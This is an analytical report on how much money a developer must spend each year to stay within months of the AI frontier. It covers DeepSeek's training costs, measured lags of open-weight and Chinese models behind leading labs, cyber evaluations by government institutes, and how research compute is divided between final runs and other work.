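# The minimum capital needed to stay near the AI frontier, and who can pay it from their own resources

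## The question and the argument behind it

The AI frontier is the most capable AI models that exist at a given date. The minimum capital needed to stay near it is the money a developer must spend, year after year, to keep releasing models that trail the best ones by only a few months. Companies that build the best models are leaders, and those that trail by months are followers, which can learn from what leaders have already shown to be possible. The cost of following matters to investors, governments, and people who expect the supply of money to set the pace of AI development.

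The question drew wide attention in January 2025. The month before, DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory whose founder runs a quantitative hedge fund, had released a language model called V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) showed V3 performing about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on many benchmarks, though it came slightly behind Claude on software engineering and behind both on factual questions in English. DeepSeek put V3's training cost at $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. In January it released R1, which it built on V3 and trained to reason at length before answering. R1 matched or beat OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, on several benchmarks. Press reports such as McKenna's *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (2025) mistakenly gave R1's cost as under $6 million, which was the cost of training V3. According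 to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek disclosed later that year that the extra training for R1 cost $294,000.

On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, fell 17%. The company lost $589 billion of market value, more than double the previous one-day record for any US company, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history*. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, reported that afternoon that Oracle, a large investor in data centres for AI, had also lost about 15%. Vistra, a power company whose shares had soared in 2024 on hopes of demand from AI, lost more than a quarter of its value. Investors feared that US technology companies had spent too much, because if a good model needs few chips, it also needs few data centres and little electricity.

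Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, disagreed and told clients that the fall was a chance to buy. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called Nvidia's fall baffling and argued that V3 fit a trend of falling costs that the industry already knew about. Amodei had an interest in the matter, as the head of a competitor and an advocate of tighter controls on chip exports to China. The dispute has continued. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled the leading products of Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*.

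### How a model is made, and why that takes money

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. Training a model means adjusting those numbers until the predictions are good.

Most of the model's general knowledge comes from pre-training. The developer collects an enormous amount of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network predicts each token from the ones before it, and after every batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the prediction error. DeepSeek pre-trained V3, which has 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. For leading models, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence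 on AI capabilities and risks.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers so that it produces similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely.

DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning models, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lays out one version of reinforcement learning in detail. For an experimental model called R1-Zero, the team took the V3 base model and skipped fine-tuning altogether. They gave it problems with answers that a computer program could check, and for each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. The program gave each attempt a reward, r, for a correct answer in the right format. The training algorithm then computed how far the attempt stood above or below the others in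 its group:

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training made the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that had a positive advantage and less likely to repeat those that had a negative one. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each, with multiple attempts at each problem. The model made more than five million attempts in total, some of them thousands of tokens long.

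All of this requires compute, meaning both the computing work and the chips that do it. A developer can buy chips, house them in a data centre and pay for the electricity, or it can rent them by the hour. Amodei estimated that 50,000 Nvidia chips of the generation DeepSeek used cost on the order of $1 billion, or roughly $20,000 each. The leading developers now build on a scale measured in gigawatts of electrical capacity. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information.

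The final training run, which produces the released model, is only part of the cost. The *International AI Safety Report* put the compute for a frontier run at about $500 million in early 2026 and cited projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. It noted that research and development accounts for most of AI companies' spending on compute. Researchers test many ideas at small scale before a large run, and some large runs fail or never lead to a product. Serving customers takes more chips, especially for reasoning models, which do extra computation on every question.

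### Own money and outside capital

Some developers can pay these costs with their own money, which may come from the profits of another business, a founder's fortune or, for a state, the public budget. Others need outside capital from people who want something in return.

A company that sells shares gives up part of its ownership for cash. It has nothing to repay, but it depends on what buyers think it will be worth. An investment of $10 billion buys a tenth of the company if buyers value it at $100 billion, but a fifth if they value it at $50 billion. A loan doesn't reduce the owners' share but requires fixed payments, so lenders look for steady income, which a young AI company may not have. Under a lease, someone else buys the chips or the building and the developer pays rent, often on a contract of several years, so it needs less cash at the start. But the owner of the data centre has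 often borrowed to build it, so a bank's caution about lending can limit the developer even if the developer has never asked that bank for a loan.

The range of outside investors has widened as the sums have grown. *Funding the Future*, by the investment bank William Blair, lists venture capital firms, sovereign wealth funds, infrastructure funds, private lenders and, increasingly, individual savers among those now paying for frontier AI. Anthropic had raised billions of dollars from Google and Amazon by early 2025. OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced a $100 billion joint venture to build data centres days before Nvidia's fall. DeepSeek looked different at that point because it had the backing of a profitable hedge fund, High-Flyer, and shared the fund's chips.

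Self-funding means paying without new money from outside investors or lenders. A listed company that spends its own profits on data centres is still not entirely free of investors, because its shareholders can sell if they see too little return.

### The argument

If DeepSeek could build such a model without spending billions on chips, asked the technology site TechSpot, "what would stop everyone else doing it?" People who think that nothing much would stop them often draw a further conclusion about finance. Written out in steps, the reasoning runs as follows:

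1. A developer whose models are a few months behind the best ones counts as near the frontier.
2. The cost of holding that position is modest, or falling.
3. Many companies, founders and governments can pay that cost from their own resources.
4. Therefore, if investors and lenders become less willing to fund AI, only the very largest training runs will shrink or stop.

According to this argument, money matters a great deal at the top, where a single training run may cost billions of dollars, but everyone below that level would carry on much as before.

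### Why a financial brake matters

Some people who worry about advanced AI think that a fall in share prices, higher interest rates or a year of disappointing revenue could slow work on larger models without any new law or treaty. A few activists would welcome a crash for this reason, while others merely expect that one would delay the most powerful systems by some years.

The idea that less money would mean slower progress has some support. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that companies may cut their investment sharply if it doesn't produce revenue. The compute used to train leading models has been growing about fivefold a year, and that growth would slow substantially without continued investment. More of the progress would then have to come from better algorithms.

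Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to work out the size of the effect. They measured progress by an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a human would need. In their model the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so efficiency depends on compute too. Once the two effects settle into a steady pattern, the result is simple:

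growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

Here c is a constant, which the team estimated from OpenAI's record between 2018 and 2025. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. The team then used OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows after about 2028, to make a forecast. In it, agents that succeed at month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as they would have if the old trend had continued. For a success rate of 80%, the delay is seven years.

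These numbers depend on the strong assumption that compute, not research labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms. The model therefore excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research enough to make up for scarce chips. It also describes a single leader and leaves out followers that copy the leader's methods or train on its outputs. The argument about DeepSeek is relevant to the brake because of such followers.

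If scarce funding slows the leading developers while followers keep funding themselves, the best models will improve more slowly, but the followers will narrow the gap, and more developers will have models close to the best. This would still be a success for someone mainly worried about how soon the most powerful systems arrive, but it would do much less for someone who fears that many companies and states will hold dangerous capabilities at once.

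### What each premise depends on

Premise 1 depends on what "near" means. Amodei's summary was that V3 came close to US models seven to ten months older, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained much better at real-world coding. So a model can score about as well as the leaders on published tests and still be well behind them in practical work. How much a lag matters depends on what the model is used for. Axios reported in 2026 that most corporate AI work does not need the smartest model available, so a lag of some months may not matter to a business doing such work. It may matter much more to a government that fears a rival's cyber weapons.

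The concepts of cost and imitation both test premise 2. Cost matters because the price of one training run can be a small part of what a laboratory spends. Gavin Baker, an investor whom McKenna quoted on the day of the crash, accepted that a $6 million run could produce a model as good as R1, but only for a laboratory that had already spent hundreds of millions on research and had access to much larger clusters of chips. There is also a difficulty with the word "falling". Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability was dropping about fourfold a year, but he expected developers to spend the savings on smarter models, which would move the frontier. He also thought R1 came at an unusually cheap moment, when reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that small sums bought large gains and several companies could keep up for a while. He expected this to end as everyone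 spent more.

A follower's costs may be low partly because it imitates the leaders. Baker doubted that DeepSeek could have trained R1 without access to OpenAI's models. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can spread advanced capabilities quickly but requires a stronger model to exist first. To the extent that followers depend on distillation, premise 2 holds only while someone else keeps paying to develop frontier models.

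Premise 3 depends on whether an actor can pay from its own resources. A company may have the cash but prefer to spend it on something else, and a founder's fortune may consist mostly of shares that would lose value in a downturn. A government can raise taxes or borrow but may lack engineers.

The step from the premises to the conclusion depends on the idea of a binding constraint, a limit that would change what somebody does if it were loosened or tightened. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying, "Money has never been the problem for us", and naming the US bans on shipments of advanced chips as the real obstacle. If he was right, DeepSeek was short of chips, not money, so tighter capital markets would have had little direct effect on it. They could still have affected it indirectly, by slowing the leaders it learned from.

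## What "near the frontier" means and how far behind followers are

Most published estimates put the best followers between three and ten months behind the frontier. They vary because analysts use different tests, different rules for deciding when a follower has caught up, and different dates for the same model. Nearly all the estimates are for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because leading Chinese laboratories mostly publish their weights and leading American ones mostly do not.

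### Time, score and compute

Suppose that L(t) is the best score any leader has reached on some test by date t, and F(t) is the best score any follower has reached. Distance from the frontier can then mean several things:

- Backward-looking lag: the time since L first reached F(today), or how long ago the frontier stood where the follower stands now.
- Forward-looking lag: the time until F reaches L(today), or how long the follower will need to get to today's frontier.
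- Score gap: L(today) − F(today).
- Compute gap: the leader's training compute divided by the follower's.

People who say a model is "four months behind" nearly always mean the backward-looking lag, because it depends only on known dates, while the forward-looking lag has to be forecast.

Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released on 27 January 2026, shows how much these measures can differ. It scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests. The frontier had passed that level in August 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150, so the backward-looking lag was a little under six months. The best public model in January scored 154, so the score gap was six points. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or arithmetic operations, and more speculatively that OpenAI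 used eleven times as much for GPT-5. Yet xAI's Grok 4 scored slightly below K2.5, even though its estimated training compute of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was almost 90 times as large. A compute gap therefore can't be converted into a fixed number of months, let alone a budget.

Score gaps and time lags are easier to connect. If both sides improve at steady rates, then:

backward-looking lag = score gap ÷ leaders' gain per year

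forward-looking lag = score gap ÷ followers' gain per year

The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's public models were improving by about 18 points a year on Epoch's index and Moonshot's by about 14. At those rates, an eight-point gap would mean that Anthropic reached Moonshot's current level a little over five months ago (the backward-looking lag) and that Moonshot will need about seven months to reach Anthropic's current level (the forward-looking lag). The forward-looking lag is longer whenever followers improve more slowly than leaders.

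Real progress is less regular. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026). Its successor, Fable 5.2, came out little more than two months after it and scored 174, eight points higher (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In early 2026, open-weight models were also eight points behind the frontier on average, a gap Epoch AI then counted as four months.

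### One model, two lags

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and many people concluded that China had caught up. scaling01 used two indices to date the model.

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, is a weighted average of benchmark scores. K3 placed above Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and below Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days old, so it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on this index. On Epoch's index, K3's preliminary score of 155.5 fell between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex from February and GPT-5.4 from March, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

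The indices disagree partly because of how they combine results. Artificial Analysis chooses the weights itself, and 58% of the total goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, at which K3 was strong. Epoch AI estimates the importance of each benchmark from the data, with a model that psychologists use for exams:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability at which a model would score 50%), and s is the slope, or how sharply scores rise around that point. A computer fits all these numbers at once, so benchmarks that separate strong models from slightly weaker ones have the most influence. K3 did poorly on one such benchmark, a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath, where it trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

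Even the longer lag is uncertain, because the 90% interval for K3's score ran from about 154 to 158. Based on Epoch AI's scores for earlier models, a score of 158 implies a lag of roughly three months, and 154 a lag of roughly seven.

The forward-looking lag is longer still. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview under a restricted programme in April 2026, and scaling01 estimated its score at 161. This did not affect the backward-looking lag, because K3 scored far below Mythos. If Chinese models continued on their trend, they would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic's launch. Moonshot's own trend was steeper, and on it the company would reach that score in late December 2026, eight to nine months after the launch.

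### Average lags on a general index

The gap for a single model depends partly on when it happened to be released, so averages are more informative. In October 2025 Epoch AI plotted the best open-weight score and the best overall score over time and measured the gap in months between the two lines. Since January 2023 the average had been 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3. An open-weight model counted as matching an older leader if the difference in their scores was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for example, counted as matching GPT-4 with 125 points against 126, about 14 months after GPT-4 came out. At times the gap vanished. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was on a par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

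In its May 2026 update, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of four months so far that year. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model and found the latest date when the frontier was not significantly better. To judge significance, they randomly resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. They counted the open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is generous because a model that is probably still weaker can pass. When the researchers required a higher score outright, the average lag grew to six months. The rise from 3.5 to four months doesn't establish that the gap widened, because it is well within the margin of error and the procedure changed between the two estimates.

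Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but their lag is longer than that of open-weight models overall, partly because Meta, an American company, made many of the best open-weight models in the early years. Epoch AI also used a stricter rule for the Chinese comparison, counting two models as equal only if their scores were within one point.

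The open-weight averages exclude followers that keep their weights private, and some of these are closer to the frontier. Meta's Muse Spark, a closed model from April 2026, scored 155 on Epoch's index, a level the frontier had reached only two months earlier.

### Public and private tests

Developers can train a model for a benchmark if they can see its questions. Some do so deliberately, by building training exercises that closely resemble the test, while others fail to remove the questions from their training data. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, which suggests that developers of open-weight models tune more aggressively to the public ones.

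The lag between closed and open-weight models can be measured on each benchmark by comparing the dates when each type first passed the same score. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, 4.3 months later. About 110 usable pairs of dates are available across 17 benchmarks. In 2026, the lag is roughly 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. On both kinds, it was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

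The lag measured on private benchmarks may be somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower the score. Some private benchmarks are also not fully private, and the known leaks favoured closed models. Still, these flaws alone are unlikely to explain a lag nearly twice as long.

Private benchmarks may also overstate how close followers are to the frontier, because they too consist mostly of well-defined problems whose answers a computer can check. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) argued that the leading American laboratories have a better sense of which abilities matter in practice. They have more customers, and so more evidence of where their models fail at real work.

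### Cyber and other domains

A follower can be close to the frontier in one field and far behind in another. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability and found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the strongest open-weight model was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

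AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks and a model may get stuck for lack of persistence and planning rather than hacking skill. But the result fits a wider suspicion that followers fall further behind on long tasks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

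Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch's index built from cyber tests. In October 2026 the top open-weight model was GLM-5.3, which matched the score of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI has also tested visual and spatial reasoning by asking models about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag on that test at about seven months. The best scores on it had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months.

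AISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from October 2026, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that it did about as well as the Anthropic model, which dates from June, and concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same.

### Release dates and unreleased models

The lag also depends on the day it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, the overall leader, Fable 5.2, had 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a score Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

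When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. It grew to 93 over the next 29 days because no better open-weight model came out. Moonshot had also been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and counted from that day, the lag on the same index would have been 52 days. A follower's lag typically looks shortest just after it releases a model, which is also when people write about it most.

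A more serious problem is that outsiders can date only the models that companies release. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They assumed that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, about 114 days before Anthropic released Fable 5, a closely related model, to the public.

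If the lag is supposed to compare what laboratories can do, it should run from the end of one company's training to the end of the other's:

true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

If a follower appears to be five months behind, but the leader held its model back for 114 days and the follower held its own back for one month, the true lag is nearly eight months. scaling01 thinks followers tend to have shorter delays because American laboratories test more thoroughly for safety, which may take an extra month. Leaders may also hold back a model for commercial or legal reasons. When K3 came out in July, scaling01 suspected that Anthropic had already finished training Fable 5.1, which was released at the start of September.

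This correction makes the lag longer, but it doesn't show that the lag has been growing. Cloutier and colleagues point out that long delays are not new, and that GPT-4's was longer than the one they assume for Mythos.

### Cycles or a steady lag

Cloutier and colleagues think that averages over several years hide a repeating cycle, in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead by finding a new way to make models more useful, and competitors then work out the method, copy it and close the gap until the next jump. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and use four benchmarks from each. Within each era, they set the best result on each benchmark to 100 and average the four scores.

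In the early scaling era, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 points, and Llama 2, the first open model to approach the frontier, scored 39.9. Open models didn't pass GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. The reasoning era began with o1-preview in September 2024, and an updated R1 caught up with it after 8.5 months. In the era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The paper concludes that the time needed to catch up has halved with each era.

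This pattern rests on three cases and on the choice of models. If the agent era starts with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which did better than Opus 4.5 on the benchmarks used, catching up took six months, and the catch-up time fell by less than a third. These times also measure how long followers took to reach the model that opened an era, and the leaders kept improving in the meantime. By the time K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

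In February 2026 Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, judged that the gap was holding at about six months. Every four to six months, he said, people come to believe it is closing because of a new open-weight model. He expected a lag of six to nine months to continue, and was surprised that the gap had not grown, given how much more the top American laboratories can spend on research.

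The evidence on whether open models are catching up is mixed. *How far behind is open-source AI?* calculates that the lag on the Intelligence Index fell from almost ten months for DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months in mid-2026. Epoch's index shows no such fall, and the private benchmarks suggest that the lag has grown. The results may differ partly because the Intelligence Index gives so much weight to coding, where Lambert expected open models to stay close because public code is plentiful and a computer can check the results.

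The two views are also partly compatible, since a gap that repeatedly opens and closes can have a stable average. They differ on how quickly followers will catch up after a leader's next jump. If catching up keeps getting faster, followers should match Mythos Preview well before March 2027, the date implied by scaling01's trend for Chinese models. If the lag is steady, they should match it around then.

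Either pattern supports the capital argument's claim that several followers have stayed within a year of the frontier, but neither explains how they did it.

### When a few months matter

In cybersecurity, a lag of four to seven months means that defenders who can use the best closed models have only that long to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get open models of similar ability. While only closed models have a dangerous skill, their developers can watch for misuse and ban users. Once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, anyone can remove its safeguards, and no one can recall the copies.

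Software companies often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described a wave of critical vulnerabilities in October 2026 as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. For a government worried about such attacks, the absolute capability of the best open-weight model matters more than how far it trails the leaders.

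Months may matter even more if AI systems speed up AI research. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months in models' time horizons at a 50% success rate. The horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag corresponds to a ratio:

leaders' time horizon ÷ followers' time horizon = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.7

If AI research accelerated and the doubling time fell to two months, the same lag would mean the leader's models could do tasks more than four times as long as the follower's could. A leader might also use its better models to extend its lead. So far this advantage is uneven, since K3 was already at the frontier in writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which is useful for running experiments.

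For routine paid work, the lag matters much less, because the tasks don't get harder as models improve. A company sorting invoices needs a model that can do it reliably, and gains little from one that can also prove theorems. Mozilla found that either kind of model is good enough for tasks of under eight hours. Price then matters more. AISI estimated that a long attempt at its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5, which got about equally far. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive business automation.

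Harder professional work falls somewhere in between. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but their firm preferred Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better tools around it.

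## What the cost of a model includes

Published figures for the cost of DeepSeek's models range from $294,000 to about $2.5 billion, mostly because analysts count different things. Four quantities all go by the name of "the cost" of a model:

- Final training run: the computing for that run alone.
- Research compute: a year's spending on all the computing that goes into developing models. It covers experiments, synthetic data, failed runs and models that never come out, as well as the final runs.
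- Programme cost: a year's research compute plus staff and data.
- Purchase price of the chips: the cash an owner pays at the start for hardware that will work for several years.

The cost of final runs is part of research compute, which is part of programme cost. Buying chips is an alternative to renting them, so adding the purchase price to a year of rental fees would count the same chips twice. Serving users is a fifth cost. It grows with the number of customers, and some followers avoid it.

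Programme cost is the most useful measure of the minimum capital needed to stay near the frontier, because a follower has to pay it every year. The purchase price also matters if the follower wants to own its chips.

### DeepSeek's figures for V3 and R1

DeepSeek estimated V3's cost at $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million hours of work on H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 designed to comply with US export rules. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* splits the hours by stage, and *DeepSeek-R1* does the same for the reasoning models.

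| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3: total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1: training of the experimental R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creation of fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training of R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
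| R1: total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which took 3.7 days, or about 180,000 chip-hours, to process each trillion tokens. It used 512 chips for the reasoning models, for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and 80 hours on R1. DeepSeek disclosed the reasoning-model figures in September 2025, in the supplement to Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the Nature version of the R1 paper. R1 builds on V3, so the final runs behind it, including V3's, cost $5.87 million in total.

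The assumed rent makes little difference to the total. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the costs of several training methods using the cloud provider RunPod's April 2026 prices for H100s, $2.49 to $2.69 an hour. At those prices, V3 would have cost $6.9 million to $7.5 million.

The exclusions matter much more. The V3 total leaves out wages, as well as the earlier research and experiments that DeepSeek acknowledged excluding. DeepSeek had roughly 150 employees at the time, so at an average salary of $37,000, a year's wages would have cost as much as V3's final run. The R1 total omits preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on older chips. V3's post-training also used material from an earlier model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours DeepSeek counted for post-training seem too few to cover training that model.

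### Why $5.6 million and $1.6 billion do not conflict

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at SemiAnalysis (2025) estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost another $944 million. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s.

V3's final run used 2,048 chips for less than two months. If 50,000 chips run around the clock, they supply 438 million chip-hours a year, so the run used less than 1% of one year's supply. The rest was available for experiments, other models, customers and High-Flyer's trading, which shared the chips.

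The two estimates also price the chips differently. Dividing $1.6 billion by 50,000 gives $32,000 per chip, including its share of the server. At that price the 2,048 chips in V3's cluster cost about $66 million, nearly 12 times the rent that DeepSeek assumed. DeepSeek could keep using the chips after finishing V3, so charging their whole price to one model would make little sense.

Neither figure is the cost of DeepSeek's programme. The $5.6 million is far too low because it leaves out research and staff. The $1.6 billion is an outside estimate that covers several years of work and includes chips used for trading and for serving users. Patel and colleagues were more confident in a weaker claim, that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history.

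A fair comparison with American laboratories is between final training runs. According to Patel and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train, so V3's $5.6 million run was cheaper, but not by a factor of hundreds. Some people instead compared V3's run with the billions that Anthropic had raised, which also had to cover years of research, wages and chips.

### From FLOP to dollars

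Few developers publish their chip-hours, so outsiders usually estimate how much arithmetic a training run took and convert it into money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, used this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The peak speed comes from the chip's specification. For an H800 it is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and 1.513 × 10¹⁵ with less precise 8-bit numbers. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice. The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

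In early 2025 Epoch AI applied the same logic to V3, to check whether DeepSeek had understated its costs. Training takes about six operations per token for every parameter in use. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, so pre-training required:

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

To do this in the 2.66 million hours that DeepSeek reported, the chips needed to run at a modest 23% utilisation, so the reported hours are, if anything, high for such a model. Epoch AI attributes the low utilisation to the time chips lose exchanging data, because different parts of V3 sit on different chips.

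Someone who knew only V3's size and the amount of training data would have been much less certain about the cost of pre-training. Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Over those ranges, V3's pre-training could have cost from $2.6 million to $12 million.

The cost of reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. Before DeepSeek published R1's costs, Epoch AI put them at about $1 million, more than three times the true figure. It had guessed that each training step used 1,024 problems with 64 attempts per problem, but DeepSeek used 32 problems with 16 attempts. R1-Zero therefore made about a hundredth as many attempts as Epoch AI expected, yet used about a fifth of the expected chip time. Unless the attempts were much longer than expected, the chips did far less useful arithmetic per hour than in pre-training.

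Denain and Wu also assume low utilisation for reinforcement learning, but their range is 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The more a developer relies on this kind of training, the harder it is to estimate its costs from its total FLOP.

Some widely quoted figures have no published calculation behind them. In November 2025 the press put the cost of training Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot AI, at $4.6 million, less than the cost given for V3. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied that this "is not an official number", according to *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* (Lv, 2025). He added that the cost was hard to quantify because a major part of it was research and experiments. The $4.6 million is at best an estimate for a final run, so it doesn't measure what Moonshot spends to stay close to the leaders.

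### How much of research compute goes into final runs

When MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, they disclosed their spending on research compute. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs of the two companies' released models and compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI. The last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it.

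| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Developers pay for a model's research some months before they release it, so Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with models that came out about a quarter later. For every dollar spent on final runs, MiniMax spent $3.40 on other research compute, Z.ai about $7 and OpenAI more than $9.

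These shares are rough estimates. The largest source of uncertainty in MiniMax's share is Hailuo 02, a video-generation model whose final run may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is somewhat too low because the total still includes experiments for Hailuo. Z.ai's share is probably too high because its total includes fees to outside computing providers but not the cost of its own hardware.

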